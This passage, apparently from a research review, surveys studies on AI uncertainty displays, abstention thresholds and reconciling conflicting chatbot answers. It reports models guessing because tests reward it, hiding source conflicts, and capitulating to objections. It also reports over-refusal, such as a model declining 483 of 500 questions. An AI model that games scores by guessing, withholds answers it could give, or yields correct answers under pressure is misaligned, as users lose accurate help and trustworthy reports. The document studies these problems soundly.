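The type of indicator had a small effect on trust, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is only weak evidence against the indicators, because nobody needs a hint after seeing the correct answer, and chatbot users rarely see it. A more serious limit is that participants rated a stranger's conversation and made no decision of their own. The indicators might have a larger or smaller effect on someone about to take the medicine.

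After the answer was revealed, trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than among those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41 points). These figures average over right and wrong answers. A developer who shows too much confidence may therefore lose users' trust later, but only if users find out about the mistakes.

### When marks replace checking

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of showing users how uncertain an AI answer is. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A third group saw red shading that showed the model's uncertainty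 about each word. The rest saw no measure of uncertainty. Everyone could open links or search the web before answering.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Opened links | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
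| Each argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, although such marks are meant to encourage caution. Villavicencio and colleagues think the shading reassured people, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. Uncertainty about a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may assign similar probabilities to two synonyms in a true sentence and then assign a high probability to a false date. Some participants found the shading guided their attention, and others called it "visual noise".

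People who saw the diagram checked the AI's answers less. The diagram made them less sure of their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty information, and they agreed with the AI no more often. But they seem to have studied the diagram instead of consulting other sources. One said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information.

The diagram group may mostly have skipped searches they didn't need, since they searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones. The size of the drop in link-clicking is uncertain, because another analysis in the same study puts this group's rate at only 12% to 20%.

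The displays differed in where their information came from, as well as in their level of detail. The shading used the probabilities the model assigned to each word, whereas the bar and the diagram used estimates the model gave when asked, which are often overconfident. Better estimates might have helped people more. The questions were also so hard that people who did check often failed to find the right answer.

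A display can also lower trust without changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a 26-person test of an interface that marks the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers to scholarly questions. Participants trusted the model less when they had the marks, but they did not rely on it significantly less, and their confidence did not change significantly.

### When users distrust everything

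Users are less likely to overlook an opposing argument than a coloured word. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A simple AI model made a prediction about each review and got 12 right. Some participants saw only this model's predictions, with the supporting words highlighted. Others also saw a second model's opposite predictions, with the words supporting those highlighted.

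People who saw a second model's opposing argument followed the first model's wrong predictions significantly less often, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They also followed the wrong predictions less often than a group that saw a single model's highlighted words for and against each prediction, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the reduction.

But the second model disagreed about all 20 reviews, so participants could not use its disagreement to tell which predictions were wrong. If their accuracy did not change at all, every three-point fall in how often they followed wrong predictions must have come with a two-point rise in how often they rejected right ones. That looks more like general distrust than better judgement. This group trusted the AI least, and many participants in it wrote that they distrusted the suggestions. A few said they went with whichever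 model highlighted more words.

General distrust did little harm to these participants' accuracy, because the researchers had picked reviews on which the first model was right only 60% of the time. It was right about 87% of the time on reviews in general. If participants had seen an opposing argument for every review and reacted the same way, their accuracy would have fallen.

Reingold and colleagues also describe how to train a second model that opposes the first on any chosen review. Because the second model is trained to disagree, its argument is not evidence that the first answer is doubtful. A system that showed users such an argument would have to tell them it was produced deliberately, or they would take it for a real disagreement.

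Second opinions had the same drawback in Lu and colleagues' first experiment. Warren and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people reject both right and wrong answers more often.

### When a conflict excuses the user's own view

Users might also take a conflict between answers as permission to keep believing what they already believed. The most direct evidence for this is still one participant's remark about work-life advice in Swoopes and colleagues' study. Confidence fell slightly when panels of AI advisors disagreed, which is evidence against it. For factual questions, the idea remains a conjecture.

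The larger experiments on displays can't settle whether users side with the answer that matches what they already believed. Mishra and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of a price before showing them the advice, so we can't tell whether someone who already considered a car a bargain sided with whichever assessment agreed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer questions before and after seeing AI advice, but they tested ways of presenting a single piece of advice, such as adding a disclaimer or highlighting uncertain parts, rather than a choice between conflicting answers. A study could combine the two designs by adding one question per car, which would ask participants for their own view of the price before they saw the assessments.

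### What a useful display has to include

These failures suggest that a notice of disagreement should identify the disputed claim, show how much the dispute affects the answer's reliability, and give the user something to check.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested a display that does much of this, though it covers doubtful claims in general, not only conflicts between answers. They asked 18 people to check long AI-written texts before passing them on to a teammate. Each person worked on two texts and could make only five checks on each. For one text, each sentence had a label showing low, medium or high support. For the other, they used U-Lens, which marked specific details, ranked them by how doubtful they were, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it. One participant found that U-Lens split a sentence about someone's legal work into separate questions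 about the city, the firm and the number of firms.

With the labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged whether a statement was accurate in 72.5% of checks with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not significant. U-Lens therefore helped people decide what to check, but it is unclear whether it helped them judge accuracy.

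To show users how serious a disagreement is, a system could report how often its answer has been right on similar questions when its answers conflicted, and how often when they agreed. This would be more useful than a percentage or a count of votes. If six of ten answers are "yes", that doesn't mean "yes" has a 60% chance of being right, because ten answers from one model aren't independent evidence. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the answer was right 75% of the time in both cases, so honest designers would have had to tell users to ignore the agreement. If conflicts do predict errors in a real system, the difference between the two figures would show how much less reliable its answer is when its answers conflict.

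Users also need a way to settle the disagreement without relying on the AI. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about cars were better at rejecting wrong advice, but most users of a general chatbot have no such expertise. The contradictory population figures in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment gave readers something they could check for themselves. Ten of Mei and colleagues' participants said U-Lens helped them work out what to ask another model or look for on a web page. They did not follow it automatically, taking its main recommendation in only 43 of 90 checks.

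A short notice could cover all of this for the man who asks whether he can drink wine with his medicine: "My answers disagree about whether alcohol is safe with this medicine. When my answers to medical questions conflict, the one shown first is right about 60% of the time. Check the section on alcohol in the package leaflet." The 60% is invented, and a developer would have to replace it with a measured figure.

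Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, so that agreement can't persuade anyone. Users may then take the absence of a warning as a sign that the answer is safe. One of Mei and colleagues' participants said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, and another had not read the unmarked text carefully. Errors that a model repeats every time produce no conflict and so no warning. A system that warns only about conflicts should therefore show users what it compared, such as two answers from the same model, so that they don't mistake the comparison for a check against outside sources.

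## When should an AI decline to answer?

A system can say that it doesn't know instead of showing a user two answers that disagree. Abstaining prevents errors, but it also withholds some answers that would have been right. A developer therefore has to decide how confident the system must be before it answers.

### The threshold rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this decision into a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The developer picks a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

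$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a system loses 3 points for an error. If it is 60% confident, it can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.2 points, so it should answer.

The 90% threshold for the man with the wine came from the same arithmetic, but it applies only to the answer "safe". If the chatbot wrongly says "not safe", he only misses a glass of wine, so the chatbot could reasonably give that answer when it is much less confident. A single threshold for each question ignores this difference. A chatbot also rarely knows how much an error would harm the user. Kalai and colleagues think penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical and propose stating a threshold in each test question instead.

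### Why models guess

Most tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, which favours the ones that guess.

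OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post about the research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. It therefore has the higher accuracy, but it is the better model only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good.

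The newer, more cautious model had at least as much knowledge as o4-mini. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then told both models to make their best guess every time. The newer model's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%.

### Using disagreement to measure confidence

To apply a threshold, a system must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. It can base this estimate on whether the model's own answers disagree. In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. The table shows the results when the questions mentioned no penalty. The error rates are calculated from published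 scores, and the last column is approximate because of rounding.

| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Share of withheld answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

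The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, and most of the answers it withheld were wrong. Under the threshold rule, withholding them is worthwhile for any threshold above the figure in the last column. But the check can't guarantee high accuracy. About 87% of the answers Gemini still gave were right, and about 63% of Claude's, so neither would meet the man's 90% threshold.

A check like this would also make it harder to get a favoured answer by asking repeatedly. In the earlier example, a model answers A 20% of the time, so a user has a 67% chance of seeing A within five tries. If the system instead asks the model twice on each try, without showing the user, and answers only when both results match, it will give A 4% of the time, since $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The chance of seeing A within five tries then falls to about 18%.

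Two answers give only a rough measure of disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use more. Entropy measures how widely a set of outcomes is spread, and semantic entropy applies it to the meanings of answers, ignoring differences in wording. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used ten answers.
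2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy from the share $p_i$ of answers in each group:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose six of ten answers mean one thing, three mean another and one means a third. The entropy is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)$, or about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. The standard version of the method also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but performs about as well as this simpler one.

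To decide whether a model should abstain at an entropy of 0.90, a developer would have to test it on questions with known answers and measure how often it is right when the entropy is near 0.90, because entropy is not itself a probability of being right. The model should abstain if that accuracy is below the threshold.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it rated the right one as more certain 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models, which included Llama 2, are now old.

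### Errors that never vary

If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a date it knows well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help with such errors. Tan and colleagues found that when errors varied between samples, the method distinguished right answers from wrong ones in 82% to 92% of pairs, depending on the model and the questions. When the model repeated the same error every time, this fell to between 36% and 54%, about what guessing would achieve. The figure can be below 50% because a model sometimes varies its right answers, which makes them look less certain than an error it always repeats.

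A second model can help detect a model's errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small program to recognize errors from a model's internal activity. For one Llama model, the program identified the right answer in 79% of pairs where the error was one the model always repeated. Adding the internal activity of a different company's model as it processed the same answer raised this to 87%. The method requires access to both models' internal activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

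Disagreement between answers also doesn't show why they differ. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy could come from a gap in the model's knowledge or from some other failure. If the answers differ because of an outdated guideline, abstaining withholds an explanation the system could have given.

### Do current models know when to abstain?

When Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in the question, all four models abstained more as it rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

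Small models may not respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. Rates above 90% left little room for an increase, but four other models that abstained between 38% and 66% of the time also barely responded.

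A model that declines most questions can look careful while choosing badly which ones to decline. With a threshold of 0.5, one version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those questions, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 155 right answers to avoid about 328 wrong ones.

Moon got better results by using an external rule to decide when the models should answer than by letting them decide. In a separate chat, Moon asked each model whether its answer was right, then used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability that the answer was correct. Under a rule to answer only when that probability exceeded 50%, the models answered 46% of questions on average and got 71% of those right. When they decided for themselves, they answered 7% and got 82% right. The external rule's improvement over always abstaining was almost four times as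 large. But when Moon set up the conversion on one trivia collection and used it on another with a 75% threshold, the models scored worse than if they had always abstained.

Training a model to abstain can also be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds, and at a threshold of 0.75, the model answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question raised that share to more than 93%.

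*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no proper answer, because they involve unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and training models to reason step by step made them worse by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often register internally that a problem can't be solved, but answer it anyway. If so, part of the problem is what training has taught them to say, and better confidence estimates alone would not fix it.

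*PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist. The models invented something 33.4% of the time when asked what a made-up concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Overall rates of invention ranged from 7.3% for a small Llama model to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that were good at declining these questions also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so some of their apparent skill was general reluctance to answer.

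A model that answers more questions correctly is not necessarily more likely to abstain when it lacks an answer. According to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 by answering 57% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly. When it lacked the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate applies to the other 43% of questions, the model answered nearly 40 of every 100 questions wrongly and abstained on only about five.

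### Do users want to hear "I don't know"?

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed people pairs of ChatGPT replies to questions about recent events that the model knew nothing about. In one reply, ChatGPT said it might not know, and in the other it confidently stated something false. Participants knew that every pair contained one of each, and picked the reply they preferred. In one experiment, 71 people chose the falsehood in 247 of 355 cases (69.6%). In another, participants had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. The 80 people in that experiment still chose the falsehood in 273 of 400 cases (68.3%).

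The same people said they valued accuracy. In the second experiment, they rated the importance of providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the importance of providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. Some commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance.

It is hard to know how seriously to take the participants' choices. They earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work and had no use for the answers. In the second experiment, people with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, while those with more education chose it 16% of the time and those with less chose it 10%. The last two groups together probably contained only about a dozen people, but a gap that large suggests some participants misunderstood the task or clicked through it. Someone may also prefer a reply because it looks more complete, without believing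 it.

ChatGPT sometimes asks users which of two replies they prefer. Even careless choices matter if developers train models on them, and Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues warn that such training could encourage falsehoods. A model could then learn to guess instead of declining to answer, both from users' choices and from its tests.

### What happens after "I don't know"

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues measured people's preferences, but none of the experiments described here tracked what users did after a chatbot declined to answer. We therefore don't know how many would search, ask another AI or fall back on what they already believed.

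Suppose a man is 70% confident that wine is safe with his medicine, and a chatbot tells him it doesn't know. He should remain 70% confident, since he would probably have got the same reply whether or not it was safe. If he stops there, he will go with what he already believed. He would end up with the same answer if he had received contradictory answers and picked the one he already favoured, although abstention gives him no new excuse to feel surer. If he instead asks another chatbot that always guesses, he ends up with a less careful adviser because the first one abstained.

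In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, participants who saw the AI's answers without hedges were right about 95% of the time when the AI was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who saw no AI answers, but could use other sources, were right 74% of the time. These figures suggest, roughly, that people would do better without the AI's answer if it had less than about a two-thirds chance of being right, because $0.67 \times 0.95 + 0.33 \times 0.33$ is about 0.74. If people without the AI had guessed between yes and no, its answer would have been worth giving whenever it had more than about a 27% chance of being right.

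The right threshold depends partly on how well users manage alone. These estimates assume that people would do equally well alone on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong, which may not be true. People who never had an AI answer may also behave differently from people whose chatbot has just declined to give one.

### Saying what is known

A system that isn't confident in a specific answer can give a vaguer one instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least $t$. They asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, but "sometime in autumn" would have been right.

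Suppose a model is 30% sure of the day and 90% sure of the season. The correct day earns 1 point, the correct season alone earns half a point, an error loses 3 points, and abstaining scores 0. Giving the day has an expected score of $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$. Giving only the season has an expected score of $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.15$, which is better than abstaining. Tests that grade responses only as right, wrong or abstained don't reward this less specific answer. OpenAI therefore recommends partial credit for suitable expressions of uncertainty.

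Comparing a model's varying answers to a question can show which part is safe to state. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Their method treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer as doubtful, although all the answers gave the same year. A system could state only the year.

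The same approach can work for longer text. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, asked GPT-4 those questions, and measured how much its answers varied. A system that did this could remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest.

Some questions in Kirichenko and colleagues' test call for other kinds of partial answer. The system can ask for a necessary detail the user left out, point out a false premise, or, if its information may be out of date, give the date of that information and suggest where to find the current version.

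People may also receive partial answers better, since Gaertig and Simmons's participants minded hearing "not sure" but didn't mind being given a range. However, no experiment described here compares partial answers with full abstention. A partial answer can also mislead. If the chatbot tells the man only that many people drink moderately while taking medicines, that may be true, but he could easily take it as permission. It would be better for the chatbot to say that it doesn't know whether his medicine reacts with alcohol, that some medicines do so dangerously, and that a pharmacist can tell him.

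### Low confidence and other reasons to decline

A chatbot may also decline to give an answer it classifies as dangerous. It might refuse to explain how to make a poison regardless of its confidence in the method. High stakes can justify requiring more confidence for a medical answer, but a system following the threshold rule would still answer if its confidence were high enough.

Jackson and colleagues (2025, cited in Cerda-Mardini et al.) found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A worried patient might therefore get less information than a calm one who asks about the same risk, and wrongly conclude that nobody knows the answer.

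The chatbot should therefore give its real reason for declining. If it says "I don't know" about something it does know but won't discuss, it makes a false statement about itself, which would break Anthropic's honesty rules. If it says only that it can't give medical advice, the man can't tell whether its answers conflicted, the evidence is unclear, or its developer told it to avoid the subject. Only the first two are reasons for him to think the question is hard to answer.

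## How can an AI reconcile conflicting answers honestly?

A chatbot that declines to answer may withhold a helpful explanation. It reconciles conflicting answers by giving one account that states the conflict, explains it and says which answer is better supported. The right account depends on why the answers conflict.

### Four kinds of conflict

In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues paired 458 questions with web search results and asked trained annotators to decide whether the results conflicted and why. They argue that each kind of conflict calls for a different kind of response. The table adapts their scheme and adds a model's own errors, using some examples from earlier sections.

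| Cause | Question | An honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Which airport is the biggest? | "King Fahd in Saudi Arabia covers the largest area. Atlanta handles the most passengers." |
| Outdated information | How long must this teenager take preventive treatment after rheumatic fever? | "At least five years, under the Australian guideline since 2020. Some older sources give ten." |
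| Disagreement among good sources | Does fasting help people with diabetes? | "Sources disagree. A few small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs, but some advice is that people with diabetes should not fast." |
| Model error | Do more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil? | "No. I said yes, but I was wrong. Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, or roughly half." |

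A response that suits one kind of conflict can mislead in another. The fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* began on April 4, 2017, but one web page gave May 30, the date of the last episode. A model reported both as release dates, which presented the page's error as fact. Historians dispute where the hot dog originated, but a model asked about its origin described only the Chicago-style hot dog and left out the disagreement.

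Models handle real disputes worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably to 78% of questions without a conflict, but to only 36% of those on which opinions or research findings conflicted. It often gave only one side, or gave several but strongly favoured one. When Cattan and colleagues told it what kind of conflict a question involved, it responded suitably to 88% of the disputed questions. When it had to identify the kind of conflict itself first, it reached 73%, but did slightly worse on questions without a conflict. Even the best model they tested identified the kind correctly only 65% of the time. These models are now old, but a newer one would still have to identify a conflict before it could explain it.

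### Taking a vote

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to collect several answers and choose the most common. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) distinguishes self-consistency, a vote among answers from one model, from consensus across different models. In both cases, the user normally sees only the winning answer, with no sign that there was a vote.

Voting removes errors that occur by chance. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four fifths of yes-or-no questions and 20% of the time on the rest. A single answer is right 76% of the time. With enough votes, the model gets nearly all the first group right and nearly all the second group wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as votes accumulate, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of questions on which the voters are more often wrong than right.

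Voting makes matters worse on the questions in the second group. Without voting, a user who asked one of them twice would have about a one in three chance of seeing two different answers, which would warn them that the answer might be wrong. After a large vote, the user would get the same wrong answer almost every time. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports an example from a test of how well models check mathematical solutions. On one measure, voting cut the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, from 76% to 32%, because the model kept making the same misjudgement.

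Taking a vote among different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and they often make the same errors. A vote also can't show why the answers differ, so at best it gives a reason to favour one answer, which is only part of reconciling them.

### Comparing sources

A system that searches the web can compare documents instead of counting its own answers, and it usually gives the user links along with its answer. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that about 25% of unambiguous factual questions led to conflicting answers among Google's top ten results. The true figure may be lower because they used the short excerpts that Google displays. Cattan and colleagues found that such excerpts can seem to disagree when the full pages are about different things, such as the founding of Toyota and the release of its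 first car.

Liu, Ning and colleagues also asked their 12 annotators how they chose between conflicting answers. Most often they picked the answer that the most results supported. They also considered how trustworthy the source was and what they already believed. Fewer considered the date, which is what matters when a conflict comes from outdated information.

Models behave similarly. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and varied the source of each fact. Most models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users, which is a reasonable starting point. But simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference, even though repetition adds no evidence when every copy comes from the same source. Extra training reduced the influence of repetition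 by up to 79% while largely preserving the preference for better sources.

A more basic failure is to choose a source without telling the user that another one disagrees. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models given about 1,000 words containing two conflicting answers nearly always returned only one. The prompt asked for only a name, but even without that restriction, the models left most conflicts unmentioned.

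Telling a model to disclose conflicts between its sources does not reliably make it do so. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, told a very small Qwen model to describe any disagreement between two documents before answering, and it did so only 35% of the time. Given documents that dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, it answered 1989, which is wrong, without mentioning the conflict. The researchers could tell from the model's internal activity which document it was going to use, and they found a separate, weaker pattern associated with disclosing the conflict. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where the instruction alone had failed. Training a model to pick better sources may therefore not make it more likely to tell users that it chose between them.

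Instructions also made little difference in newer models. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini write reports on 100 contested topics from documents that disagreed. For about 51% of the claims, some documents agreed and others disagreed. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts lowered this only to 50%. The measure is harsh, though, because it can count "one study found X" as a one-sided claim even if the next sentence gives the opposite finding.

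Liu, Halfaker and colleagues found that showing a model the specific conflict worked better than only telling it to weigh the evidence. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer questions from a truthfulness test, check its answers against each document, and answer again in light of any conflicts. Its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% with the instructions alone. Where it detected a conflict, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

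One failure they describe shows the danger of counting documents. A model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. When it reconsidered, it switched to the wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative documents described chewing gum as illegal.

### Memory against a document

A document can also conflict with what a model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave models documents containing deliberate errors. GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one 61% of the time, and Claude Opus 31% of the time. Models were more likely to keep their correct answer when they were confident in it or when the error was extreme.

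*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a similar test on five newer models, in which each was given a false sentence about, for example, who directed a film. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer, excluding replies that gave neither answer.

| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then the question | 98% | 99% | 98% |
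| Model had already answered in the same chat | 84% | 85% | 96% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 6% | 8% | 12% |

The instruction mattered far more than anything else. When GPT-5.5 and Claude had already answered, they also adopted the false answer less often on well-known subjects, about 71% of the time compared with 95% on obscure ones.

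Following a document is often what the user wants, and these models' own first answers were right only 46% to 62% of the time. But two users who word their requests differently could get conflicting answers without learning why. An honest reply would give both answers and their sources: "The document names David Nutter as the director, but I recall Gus Trikonis."

### Admitting a change

When a model finds a reason to change an answer it has already given, it can revise it openly by stating the old answer, the new one and the reason for the change. The user can then judge whether the reason is good.

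Models may not admit an error even when they can recognize it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested three small models on wrong answers that they could recognize as wrong when asked separately. They retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the questions. When they did retract an answer, it was wrong 77% to 99% of the time, so their retractions were fairly trustworthy. Retractions may be less trustworthy when a user is pressing for a change, since models often give up correct answers after a bare objection. A model that changes its answer should therefore name the fact, source or step that changed it, not just say "You're right, I apologize."

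People seem to look for such a reason themselves. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 62, 60 and 60 participants. In one kind of problem, participants read a general rule and a fact, for example that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried. They then learned something that contradicted what these implied, such as that the person could concentrate perfectly well.

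Participants could restore consistency by rejecting the fact, but they usually changed the rule. In the first study, they had to explain the contradiction, and 83% of classifiable explanations revised a rule, for instance by adding that some people cope well with worry. In the second, a supposedly trustworthy source gave them such an explanation, and 86% of their revisions went beyond rejecting a fact. In the third, the researchers replaced the general rules with several specific ones, and 67% of revisions changed more beliefs than necessary. On the simplest problems, participants made an average of 2.14 changes when one would have been enough.

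Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that people prefer revisions guided by explanations. They designed the studies so that participants would accept the new information, and none of it was a correction from an AI. The results therefore can't show whether an explanation makes people more willing to accept a chatbot's correction, but they do suggest that people will use the explanation to decide what else to doubt.

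A correction should make clear which parts of the earlier answer were wrong. If a chatbot says only that it used an old guideline, the user may discard everything it said about the treatment. It would be better to add, if true, that the new guideline changed the length of treatment but not the dose. A false explanation of the error could do more harm than no explanation, because the user may revise correct beliefs to fit it.

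### Keeping judgements independent

The methods so far leave the reconciling to the AI. Another approach is to collect human and AI judgements separately and combine them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person breaks the tie, also without help from the AI.

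This procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The gain came from the disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Right final answer, with AI advice | Right final answer, with tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, which helped when the AI was wrong but did more harm when it was right. The tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend. By these figures, the procedure gained about 7.8 points in the first row and lost about 4.3 in the second. It would cause a net loss if the AI were right in less than about 47% of disagreements, because it gains 37 points per case when the AI is right and loses 33 when the AI is wrong.

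The comparison somewhat favours the tiebreaker, because it brings in a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person works alone. Berger and colleagues also simulated the procedure by combining decisions people had already made, so their results don't show how it works in a real clinic. The procedure also depends on people's skill at the task. It did worse in three comparisons where the AI explained its advice, all of which involved detecting fake hotel reviews, a task people alone got right only 51% of the time.

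A chatbot user can use part of this method. The man who wants to know about wine and his medicine could write down his own view, ask the chatbot without revealing it, and, if the two disagree, ask a pharmacist without mentioning either answer. In *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, Marinov (2026) similarly recommends that researchers who consult several models have each one answer without seeing the researcher's opinion or the other models' answers. Marinov uses agreement and disagreement only to decide what needs checking, and leaves the final check of any fact to a reliable outside source.

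### Does a single answer hide the dispute?

The main objection to reconciliation is that a single answer can hide an unresolved dispute and take a decision away from the user. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) give reason to worry about this in *Silent Arbitration*, where they told five small and mid-sized models to play two opposing roles at once, such as adviser to the buyer and adviser to the seller. When asked directly, the models identified the roles as incompatible 72% of the time, but they mentioned the conflict in only 22% of their ordinary answers.

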